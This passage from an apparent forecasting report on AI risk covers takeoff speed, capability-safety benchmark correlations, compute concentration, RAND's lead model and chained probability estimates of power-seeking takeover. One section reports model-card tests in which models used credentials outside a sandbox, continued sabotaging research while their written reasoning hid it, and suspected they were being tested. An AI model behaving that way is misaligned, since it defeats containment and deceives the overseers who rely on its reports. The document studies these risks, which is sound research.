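If alignment difficulty and the time available are positively correlated, the two uncertainties offset each other, so the median case becomes a better guide and the forecast becomes more extreme. A negative correlation, which the simple-core argument implies, moves the forecast probability toward 50 percent. A pessimist who believes that fast takeoff and hard alignment go together therefore has a reason to be slightly less pessimistic, provided the medians stay the same, because there would also be more time if alignment turned out to be easy.

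### The case for short timelines and slow takeoff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many at the company consider short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant". Two outsiders reconstruct the case for this position in the essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though they do not fully accept it.

A slow and continuous takeoff gives governments time to respond and lets developers use each generation of AI to help align the next. The essay grants that such a takeoff would be safer if AGI came later, but argues that it is more likely if AGI comes soon. Few companies can build frontier AI now, and in the essay's view they are unusually willing to take risks seriously, so they could more easily agree to slow down at a dangerous moment. A delay might also build up a compute overhang, a stock of chips larger than developers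 are yet using for AI, which they could later put to use all at once.

The next step in the argument is that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so d is larger than b in the inequality above. Researchers can experiment on very capable systems during takeoff, and regulators tend to act only after they see a problem. Hurrying is better if the time gained during takeoff, multiplied by d, exceeds the time lost beforehand, multiplied by b. One reader of the essay guessed that a pause would gain six months before takeoff and lose three months during it, and another guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. Combining these guesses, a pause would be a net loss, with 6 units gained and 30 lost. If time during takeoff were only 1.5 times as valuable, the pause would gain 6 units and lose 4.5.

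Even then, the plan works only if W is small enough. The essay's main reason for optimism is that checking alignment research should be much easier than doing it, so people could supervise AI assistants that do most of the research. The essay describes this as the least understood part of its case. The assumption also becomes less reliable as the assistants become more capable than their supervisors.

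Whether short timelines make a fast or slow takeoff more likely depends on why AGI arrives early. If it comes early because it is easy to build, takeoff will probably be fast, which fits the link between early arrival and fast takeoff in Davidson's simulations and those of the AI Futures Project. If it comes early because companies have already used the available chips, a smaller surplus remains to speed up takeoff, which fits the claim that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. Kokotajlo's worry about large stocks of chips on long timelines rests on similar reasoning.

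Another reader objected that companies can choose whether to accelerate but cannot choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The reader compared two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration reduces the chance of survival from 1 percent to 0. In the other, surplus chips strongly affect progress and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it.

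Nearly all of that benefit comes from the second world, and the example assumes that alignment is always manageable when companies can influence the takeoff. If the two properties were independent, the favourable combination would have a probability of a quarter instead of a half, which would halve its contribution to the case for acceleration. The reader would also need estimates for the other two combinations, but did not give any.

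### What people mean by "slow takeoff"

One AI safety researcher complains that the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff make it easy to bring in other assumptions without stating them, such as that a slow takeoff means the public has recognized the danger or that alignment is much easier. The researcher would rather people named two milestones and estimated the time between them. A critic of this proposal replied that whether progress will be smooth or sudden has been one of the main cruxes in AI safety for about a decade, and that a debate about dates would leave this question out.

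Both have a point, because the argument about running out of time depends on how long takeoff lasts, while the simple-core argument depends on a sudden jump. A takeoff could last one year and still be continuous, as in the AI Futures Model, where small improvements follow one another quickly. Someone who shortens their expected takeoff from five years to one because of that model has learned about the time available, but has little new evidence that alignment methods will suddenly fail.

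### Safety scores and general capability

Existing AI systems offer some evidence on whether safer behaviour comes with greater capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first broad comparison in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored 26 chat models and 27 base models (models without the further training that turns them into assistants) on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each group, they found the axis along which the models' scores varied most and used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranks on capability and their ranks on each safety benchmark.

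The capability axis accounted for 71 percent of the variation among chat models. By the averaging count from the first section, the twelve tests are equivalent to about 1.4 independent tests, so combining them into a single capability score loses little information. Safety benchmarks were much less uniform. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability, chat models |
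|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

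Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability, which allows companies to present a more capable model as a safer one. They called this "safetywashing". Much of the link at the top of the table is close to true by definition, since a model needs knowledge to recognise a misconception. The link in the bottom row is also true by definition but runs in the other direction, because knowledge useful for weapons is itself a capability. MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy concern what models tend to do, so they are closer to alignment, and more capable models did worse on both.

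The choice of metric could decide the result. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is whether a model that is 70 percent confident is right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, while a measure that isolates calibration correlated with it at only 0.20.

These models are now old, and later studies have not found a stable relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI used in education, found a correlation of −0.35 across nine models. With so few models, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.4.

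In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that small samples can give misleading correlations. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. With seven models, two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

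The measured correlation between capability and safety also depends on what counts as safety. One benchmark asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Scores that give equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models.

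Pooling different kinds of variation can also create a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, higher knowledge scores were associated with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). After subtracting the averages for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. Models that scored unusually well on knowledge in a particular language were no harder to attack in that language.

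None of these studies follows one developer's models while holding safety work constant. Companies that build more capable models may also spend more on safety or train the models longer on tasks that reward getting results by any means. Either would produce a correlation across models without showing how much work alignment requires.

### Two findings from late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an AI. Mythos 5.2 used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Unsafe behaviour therefore does not necessarily increase with each newer model.

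The fall is probably not due to a lack of skill. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 90 percent of 1,829 known software flaws. METR also judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

Other measurements have moved in the opposite direction. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview continued attempts to compromise research in 7 percent of test cases, compared with 3 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its actions, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6. Multiplying the rates suggests that concealed sabotage was about 30 times as common in the newer model. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had continued the attempts in 12 percent of cases, so the rate also changed considerably while a single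 model was being developed.

In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is compatible with better behaviour in Anthropic's test, because an AI can misbehave less often while its remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to catch.

Neither finding measures the intrinsic difficulty of aligning much stronger systems. A rate of unsafe behaviour depends on both how hard the problem is and how much work the developer has put into it, so the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent could mean that the problem was easy or that Anthropic worked hard on it. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection against misuse also varies between companies, even though finding a general way around a model's safety rules took about 40 times as long for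 one generation of models as for the one before.

A low failure rate also doesn't show how serious the remaining failures are. Anthropic's assessment, quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, described that model as unusually reliable and well aligned, but found some of its rare failures "quite concerning". A much stronger system could do more damage with a single failure, and it might also recognise that it is being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

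Weaker oversight mainly affects practical difficulty. If researchers catch fewer failures, each year of alignment work achieves less, so b and d fall. Better inspection methods could raise them again without changing what it takes to align a superintelligence.

The sandbox result also does little to settle the argument about a simple core. People who expect a sudden jump can accept that current methods work well on current systems, because they expect the methods to fail only later. Suppose they would have given a fall of this size a 60 percent chance, and people who expect gradual progress would have given it 80 percent. A forecaster evenly divided between the two views should then raise the probability of gradual progress only from 50 to 57 percent. A stronger test would apply an alignment method developed on weak models, without changes, to much more capable ones, where the two groups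 would predict different results.

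## Concentration among AI companies

How concentrated AI development looks depends on how forecasters measure it, and the usual measures can disagree.

### Three measures

A company's share of computing power shows its means to train and run AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the owners of compute are often not its users. For example, SpaceX's AI business owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI also notes that Google splits its chips among Google DeepMind, other internal projects and cloud customers. A ranking of owners therefore understates the position of companies that rent compute.

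The number of developers within a given number of months of the leader shows how soon others could do what the leader does now, but this count depends on the cutoff. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best downloadable model 93 days behind the best proprietary one on 3 December, so a cutoff of 100 days would include the downloadable model's developer but a cutoff of 90 would not.

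Shares of revenue or users show whose products people choose. They can differ between companies much more than capability does, because customers have little reason to pay for the second-best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two downloadable Chinese models could do many of the tasks that had taken Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. If customers switched to them, revenue would become less concentrated even if no model's capabilities changed.

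An analyst can turn companies' shares into an equivalent number of equal-sized companies by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Three companies with shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent count as about 2.3 equal-sized companies. This is the formula for the eigenvalue count, with shares in place of eigenvalues.

### Links to costs, takeoff and timelines

Rising costs could force developers out. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3× a year. If computing power per dollar improves by 1.5× a year, the cost of matching the largest data centre rises 2.2× a year. A developer that can afford the largest data centre today, and whose budget grows by half each year, could in three years afford only a third of the largest one at that time.

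Meanwhile, matching the leader's earlier models gets cheaper. If algorithms also improve by 3× a year, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, and matching last year's best model costs about a tenth as much as matching this year's. Rising costs could therefore leave one or two companies at the frontier and many others a year behind.

According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a faster takeoff gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, so fewer developers matter and one of them is more likely to gain a lead large enough for world domination. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, the leader has 1.8 times the rival's effective compute. If automated research raises growth to four OOMs a year, the same three months give it ten times as much. A forecaster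 who measures concentration in months would miss this increase in the leader's advantage.

Short timelines may favour today's leaders. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the number of frontier laboratories could grow over time as others catch up, staff leave to found new ones and barriers to entry fall. Construction times also protect the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), buildings at one large Chinese site have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. At that pace, a company that starts building in 2027 will gain little compute before 2029.

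Rising costs, by contrast, would link a later arrival to more concentration, since a longer wait would price out more competitors. The effect of an early arrival also depends on its cause. Many developers will be able to afford transformative AI if it comes early because it needs little compute, but few will if it comes early because a few companies spent enormous sums. A forecaster who has not decided between these explanations has no good basis for saying whether the correlation between timelines and concentration is positive or negative.

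### What helps followers

Rivals can use a company's published methods without repeating the failed experiments that led to them. Staff take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some start competitors, as former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic.

Downloadable models spread capability most directly, because anyone with enough chips can run them, adapt them or train other models on their outputs. They do less to spread the ability to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source.

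Governments can fund projects that companies cannot afford. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Regulation can reduce or increase concentration. Competition law might break up a dominant position, but American export controls widen the gap between countries. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, conclude that the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of increasing its output, so it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

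### RAND's model of a growing lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they deploy AI and in hardware capacity. When investment responds slowly, it also tracks the gap in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two economies are equal.

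When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, the central equations are

growth of quality gap = p × quality gap + j × deployment gap

growth of deployment gap = k × quality gap + q × deployment gap.

If p is negative, the follower catches up through imitation. At p = −0.14, for example, imitation alone would halve the quality gap in five years. If p is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, so the gap feeds itself. The number q works in the same way for deployment and is always negative in the simulations. The other two describe a loop in which wider use teaches the leader how to improve its AI (j) and better AI leads to wider use (k). The lead shrinks only if

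p + q < 0 and p × q > j × k.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, p and q are −0.25, j is 0.05 and k is 0.1. The lead disappears because p × q (0.0625) is greater than j × k (0.005). In another, p and q are −0.2, and j and k are 0.9. Imitation alone would halve each gap in three and a half years, but the lead grows because j × k (0.81) is far greater than p × q (0.04).

Hardware creates a second feedback loop. The leader's higher income pays for more chips, and more chips allow wider deployment, which improves its AI and raises its income again. A chip shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, since the follower has less money to overcome its own shortage. Slow investment mostly delays the growth of the income gap.

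Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The conditions for a shrinking lead held in about 21 percent of them. The length of the head start hardly affected this share, but longer head starts led to larger gaps. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of simulations with a three-month head start and 62 percent of those with a two-year head start.

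These percentages depend heavily on the range for p. Sytsma drew p uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the simulations, and under the equations the lead always grows when p is positive. By a rough calculation, a hundredfold gap appeared in 78 percent of simulations with positive p and 5 percent of those with negative p. The lead shrank in more than half of the simulations with negative p.

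The upper limit of 0.50 builds in a link between takeoff speed and concentration. Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage. With software progress at 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale,

p ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53,

which Sytsma rounded down. Takeoff speed is multiplied by the share of the advantage that rivals fail to copy, so if they copied everything at once, a faster takeoff would not concentrate AI at all. Nobody has measured that share.

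Sytsma also drew the inputs independently, including the rates at which the gaps in quality, deployment and hardware close. Free movement of staff, methods and equipment would probably speed up all three. The chance that all three rates fall in the fastest fifth of their ranges is 0.8 percent if they are independent and about 5 percent if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The chances are the same for the slowest fifth, so independent draws produce too few scenarios in which movement is very free or very restricted.

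The follower can also do less when p is positive. In one set of tests, the follower waited until the income gap was fivefold and then restricted the leader's access to chips and ability to expand. Medium-strength restrictions prevented 68 percent of the hundredfold gaps when p was negative but only 6 percent when it was positive.

The model concerns economies, so it does not predict how many companies will compete within the leading economy. It assumes that AGI can replace all human labour and that developers can control it. If alignment is difficult, a leader might have to delay deployment, which would weaken both loops.

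### Compute and capability in 2026

The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an Epoch AI analysis (Cottier and Bye, 2026), estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, and sales data to work out which chips it probably contains. They estimate that its computing capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

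Comparing only the largest sites makes a country that spreads its chips widely look weaker than it is. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and by August 2026 Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the available stock of its main chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Site size still matters for training, because a very large training run is easier at a single large site, but developers can divide small experiments and customer requests among many sites.

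National totals show a smaller gap. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's estimates, gives the United States 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and China about 10 percent. China's share by number of chips is 18 percent, but its chips are weaker on average. The gap shrinks further in broader measures that include ordinary computing. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares the power capacity of all data centres and notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a Chinese engineer's figures for all kinds of computing.

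| What is compared | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (H100-equivalents) | 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 (share of world) | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| Power capacity of all data centres | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |
| All computing capacity (share of world) | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

The gap in capability looks smaller than the gap in AI compute. Raschka took each downloadable model's score on a common index and found when a public proprietary model first reached it. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, only because no better downloadable model had come out in the intervening 29 days. The best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

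Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put downloadable models four months behind in June, slightly more than in October 2025. The AI Futures Project also cited a gap of about four months for Chinese models in August, but suspected the true gap was larger because no Chinese model seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities.

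If capability depended only on national compute, China's lag should be longer. A sevenfold compute gap is 0.86 orders of magnitude, which takes about ten months to close when effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. A lag of three or four months corresponds to only about a twofold gap.

Part of the explanation is that national totals are a poor guide to how much compute a single developer can use. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times Horinger's capacity, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also notes that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine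 who uses it.

Copying also helps explain how Chinese developers keep up. Tests of public models may understate the gap because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. How much each explanation contributes matters for forecasts. Stricter export rules could lengthen the lag if Chinese developers keep up mainly with rented chips. If they rely mainly on copying, more chips might not help them overtake the leaders, and greater secrecy would hurt them more than a chip shortage.

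Compute and capability may also become more closely linked during takeoff. Once AI does most AI research, a country with seven times the compute could run up to seven times as many automated researchers and still have more chips for their experiments. A forecaster who estimates this link from capability lags in 2026 may underestimate how much a compute advantage will matter later.

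## Risk estimates that multiply a chain of probabilities

Many estimates of the risk from AI treat catastrophe as the last of several steps. For example, developers build a sufficiently powerful AI, it pursues goals nobody intended, and people fail to stop it. The forecaster gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Alignment difficulty or takeoff speed can affect several steps at once, so the final estimate depends on how the forecaster handles the correlation between steps.

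### The chain rule

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that three events all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This holds for any number of steps, however strongly the events are correlated. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), generally gives the wrong answer unless the events are independent.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each 60 percent likely. If the steps are independent, the chance of all six is 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or 4.7 percent. Now suppose a hidden factor, such as how hard AI is to control, makes every step 90 percent likely in half of cases and 30 percent likely in the other half. Each step is still 60 percent likely overall, but the chance of all six is the average of 0.9<sup>6</sup> and 0.3<sup>6</sup>, which is 26.6 percent. The catastrophe is almost six times as likely as it would be if the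 steps were independent, even though the correlation between any two steps is only 0.375.

A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden factor can get the right answer by updating after each step. After the first step happens, the chance of being in the dangerous half rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the second step becomes 75 percent likely instead of 60. The remaining four steps have conditional probabilities of 84, 88, 89 and 90 percent, and the product of all six is again 26.6 percent.

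Correlation has the opposite effect when any one of several events would be enough to cause the outcome. In the same example, the chance that at least one of the six happens falls from 99.6 percent under independence to 94.1 percent. A forecaster who lists several routes to catastrophe and treats them as independent will overestimate the risk if the routes share causes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

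Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI will take power from humans by 2070 and so destroy most of the value of humanity's future. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records on past questions. Twenty-one of them answered alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then let them challenge one another, added more forecasters and collected final answers in May 2023. The table gives the medians of those final answers.

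| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
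| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true. The estimates therefore already account for correlation between the premises, and multiplying them is valid even if that correlation is strong. For example, Carlsmith gives the third premise 40 percent if there are strong incentives to build the systems, but 35 percent in a shorter version of the argument that leaves incentives out. With an 80 percent chance of strong incentives, these estimates imply only about 15 percent if incentives are weak, because 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35.

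The shorter version has three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and also gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith considers this a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six-premise version. Putting low-end and high-end estimates into the six-premise version gives anything from about 1 to 40 percent. Drawing each premise's probability separately from a range narrows the spread, but Carlsmith notes that this misses some correlations. The first method assumes that the probabilities rise and fall together and the second assumes that they are unrelated, so a realistic range probably lies between the two.

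By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising only the two 40 percent premises to 56 percent each would be enough to reach 10 percent. Someone who concluded that AI is harder to control than they had thought might well raise both.

### Do the superforecasters' products match their direct estimates?

The superforecasters' final median estimates for the individual steps multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median direct estimate for the whole chain was 1 percent. Part of the gap may arise because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. In the first round, the median direct estimate was lower than the product of the medians, at 0.3 percent compared with 0.9 percent.

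Some individuals also gave direct estimates of the overall risk that were far higher than the product of their own answers. One forecaster's answers multiply to 0.4 percent, but that person's direct estimate was 15 percent. Another's multiply to 0.007 percent, but the direct estimate was 5 percent. These forecasters may have been thinking of catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false, or they may have judged the later premises without assuming the earlier ones.

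The first-round answers also show how much belief correlation can matter. Twenty forecasters gave a number for every premise. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 0.9 percent. Multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the products gives 1.5 percent, which is higher because some forecasters gave fairly high answers throughout the chain. However, two people account for about 80 percent of the second figure, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

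The superforecasters thought the first three premises together were twice as likely as Carlsmith did, and the last three together about fifty times less likely. The difference therefore does not look like the general feeling of doom that Heninger suspected. The superforecasters expected powerful AI and difficult alignment, but they also expected people to prevent or contain the damage. Their answer to the last premise may reflect ethics more than forecasting, because it depends on how bad a future run by AI would be.

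In answer to separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance that losing control of it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying those two answers gives 2.4 percent, which is higher than the risk from the six premises, although the shorter chain allows another 130 years for the catastrophe.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

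In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry, the health economist Bates argued that forecasters overestimate the risk because they multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain each guess is. Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain to ask about the risk if AGI is invented, and collected answers from 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

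Bates then ran 5,000 Monte Carlo simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers. The method comes from a 2018 analysis of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations if there should be many. That analysis found that the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance of there being none.

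About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. Most results are low because a single low answer keeps the product low, however high the other answers are. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth answer of 100 percent would not raise that. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the typical answer to each question.

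The main objection is to the choice of average. When a simulation draws each step separately, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, apart from sampling error. Here the two figures were 9.65 and 9.74 percent, so accounting for uncertainty in the inputs did not change the expected risk. The 18.7 and 1.6 percent figures instead use the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies n odds together and takes the nth root. Averaging the answers to each question this way and then multiplying the results gives 18.7 percent, while multiplying first and then averaging the products gives 1.6 percent.

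The critics are right that someone deciding how to bet, or how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, should use the ordinary average of the probabilities rather than the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose an event is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of happening. Its overall probability is 25 percent, so a bet that wins $80 if it happens and loses $20 if it doesn't earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9 percent, at which the bet would appear to lose $11 on average.

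The reply is that either average hides how widely the risk could vary, which can matter more than the average itself. If a homeowner estimates a 10 percent yearly chance of fire because a few houses in the area have dangerous wiring and the rest are safe, the owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. Bates similarly recommends more research into whether we live in a world where the risk from AI is high or low.

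This is good advice if the simulated risks correspond to facts that researchers could discover, but the survey answers don't show whether they do. One respondent might give alignment failure a 50 percent chance because it depends on events that nobody can predict. Another might give the same answer because they think alignment is equally likely to be almost trivial or almost hopeless. Research could reduce the second respondent's uncertainty much more than the first's, but the simulation treats their answers as identical. Its spread reflects only how much respondents disagree, so there would be none if they all gave the same answers.

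### What correlated draws would change

Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the essay's example, if the best route to AGI turns out to be simulating a human brain, alignment might be easy because the AI would start with human values. The draw for how AGI arrives should then affect the draw for alignment. Bates tried to model this dependence and concluded that the problem was not fatal, but that solving it would take a better statistician.

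Drawing answers separately for each question also pools opinions incorrectly. Suppose half the respondents answer 90 percent to all six questions and the other half answer 30 percent. If we trust both groups equally, the pooled chance of catastrophe is 26.6 percent, as in the example with the hidden factor. As with the two camps in the first section, each step that occurs gives the pessimists' later answers more weight. Separate draws mix optimists' and pessimists' answers across the questions and give 4.7 percent.

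The table shows what happens as the draws become correlated. The middle row assumes that one common factor links all six.

| Correlation between draws | Average risk | Simulations with risk below 1% | Simulations with risk above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 34% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 48% | 19% |
| 1 | 26.6% | 50% | 50% |

Correlation raises the average risk and makes both very low and very high risks more common. It therefore supports Bates's claim that many simulated worlds have very low risk, but undermines the reassuring headline. The geometric mean of the odds rises only from 2.0 to 2.8 percent between the first and last rows.

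Bates's survey shows signs of such correlation. Three of the 42 respondents gave answers below 10 percent to at least three of the six questions. If the same number of low answers had been scattered at random, we would expect only about 0.3 respondents to do so. Keeping each respondent's six answers together raises the geometric mean from 1.6 to about 2.3 percent, although missing answers may explain part of the difference.

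Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk have a geometric mean of 23.2 percent, ten times the 2.3 percent obtained by multiplying their own probabilities for the six steps. A few very low answers greatly reduce the lower figure, and dropping the most extreme answers to each question raised the simulated result from 1.6 to about 7 percent. Even so, many respondents evidently did not think of their overall estimate as the product of the six probabilities.

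### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Two forecasters used the same approach for timelines and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. They set a high bar, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Superhuman AI that was very expensive, or cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities, would not count.

In the chain, someone must first invent suitable algorithms (60 percent), AI must be able to learn faster than humans do (40 percent), and running costs must fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's (16 percent). Robots must also become cheap and capable, and the production of chips and electricity must increase massively (46 percent). Finally, regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression must not derail progress. The four probabilities given here multiply to 1.8 percent, and the other six steps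 reduce that by a factor of about four.

Critics objected that success at one step raises the odds of the next. Cheap AI labour, for example, would give companies a strong reason to build chip factories. The forecasters replied that their figures already allow for this. Their 46 percent estimate for chips and electricity assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and would have been far lower without that assumption. If their conditional estimates are sound, this fully answers the charge that they assumed independence.

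Another objection to multiplying a chain of probabilities is that the steps are not all necessary. Suppose that transformative AI needs 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that hardware and algorithms each have a 50 percent chance of contributing at least 3 by the deadline. If their contributions are independent and follow bell curves, the chance that both reach 3 is 25 percent. But the chance that they add up to at least 6 is 50 percent, because a surplus in one can cover a shortfall in the other. The chain rule gives the probability that every listed step happens, which is only a lower bound on the probability of the outcome if the outcome can also occur without one of them.

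The forecasters thought that a result above 10 percent would require unreasonably high probabilities. With ten steps, the probabilities would need to average about 79 percent. That is not extreme for steps that share causes. In the six-step example, each step looks only 60 percent likely beforehand, but the last four conditional probabilities are all above 80 percent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

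The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance and multiplied them to get about 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

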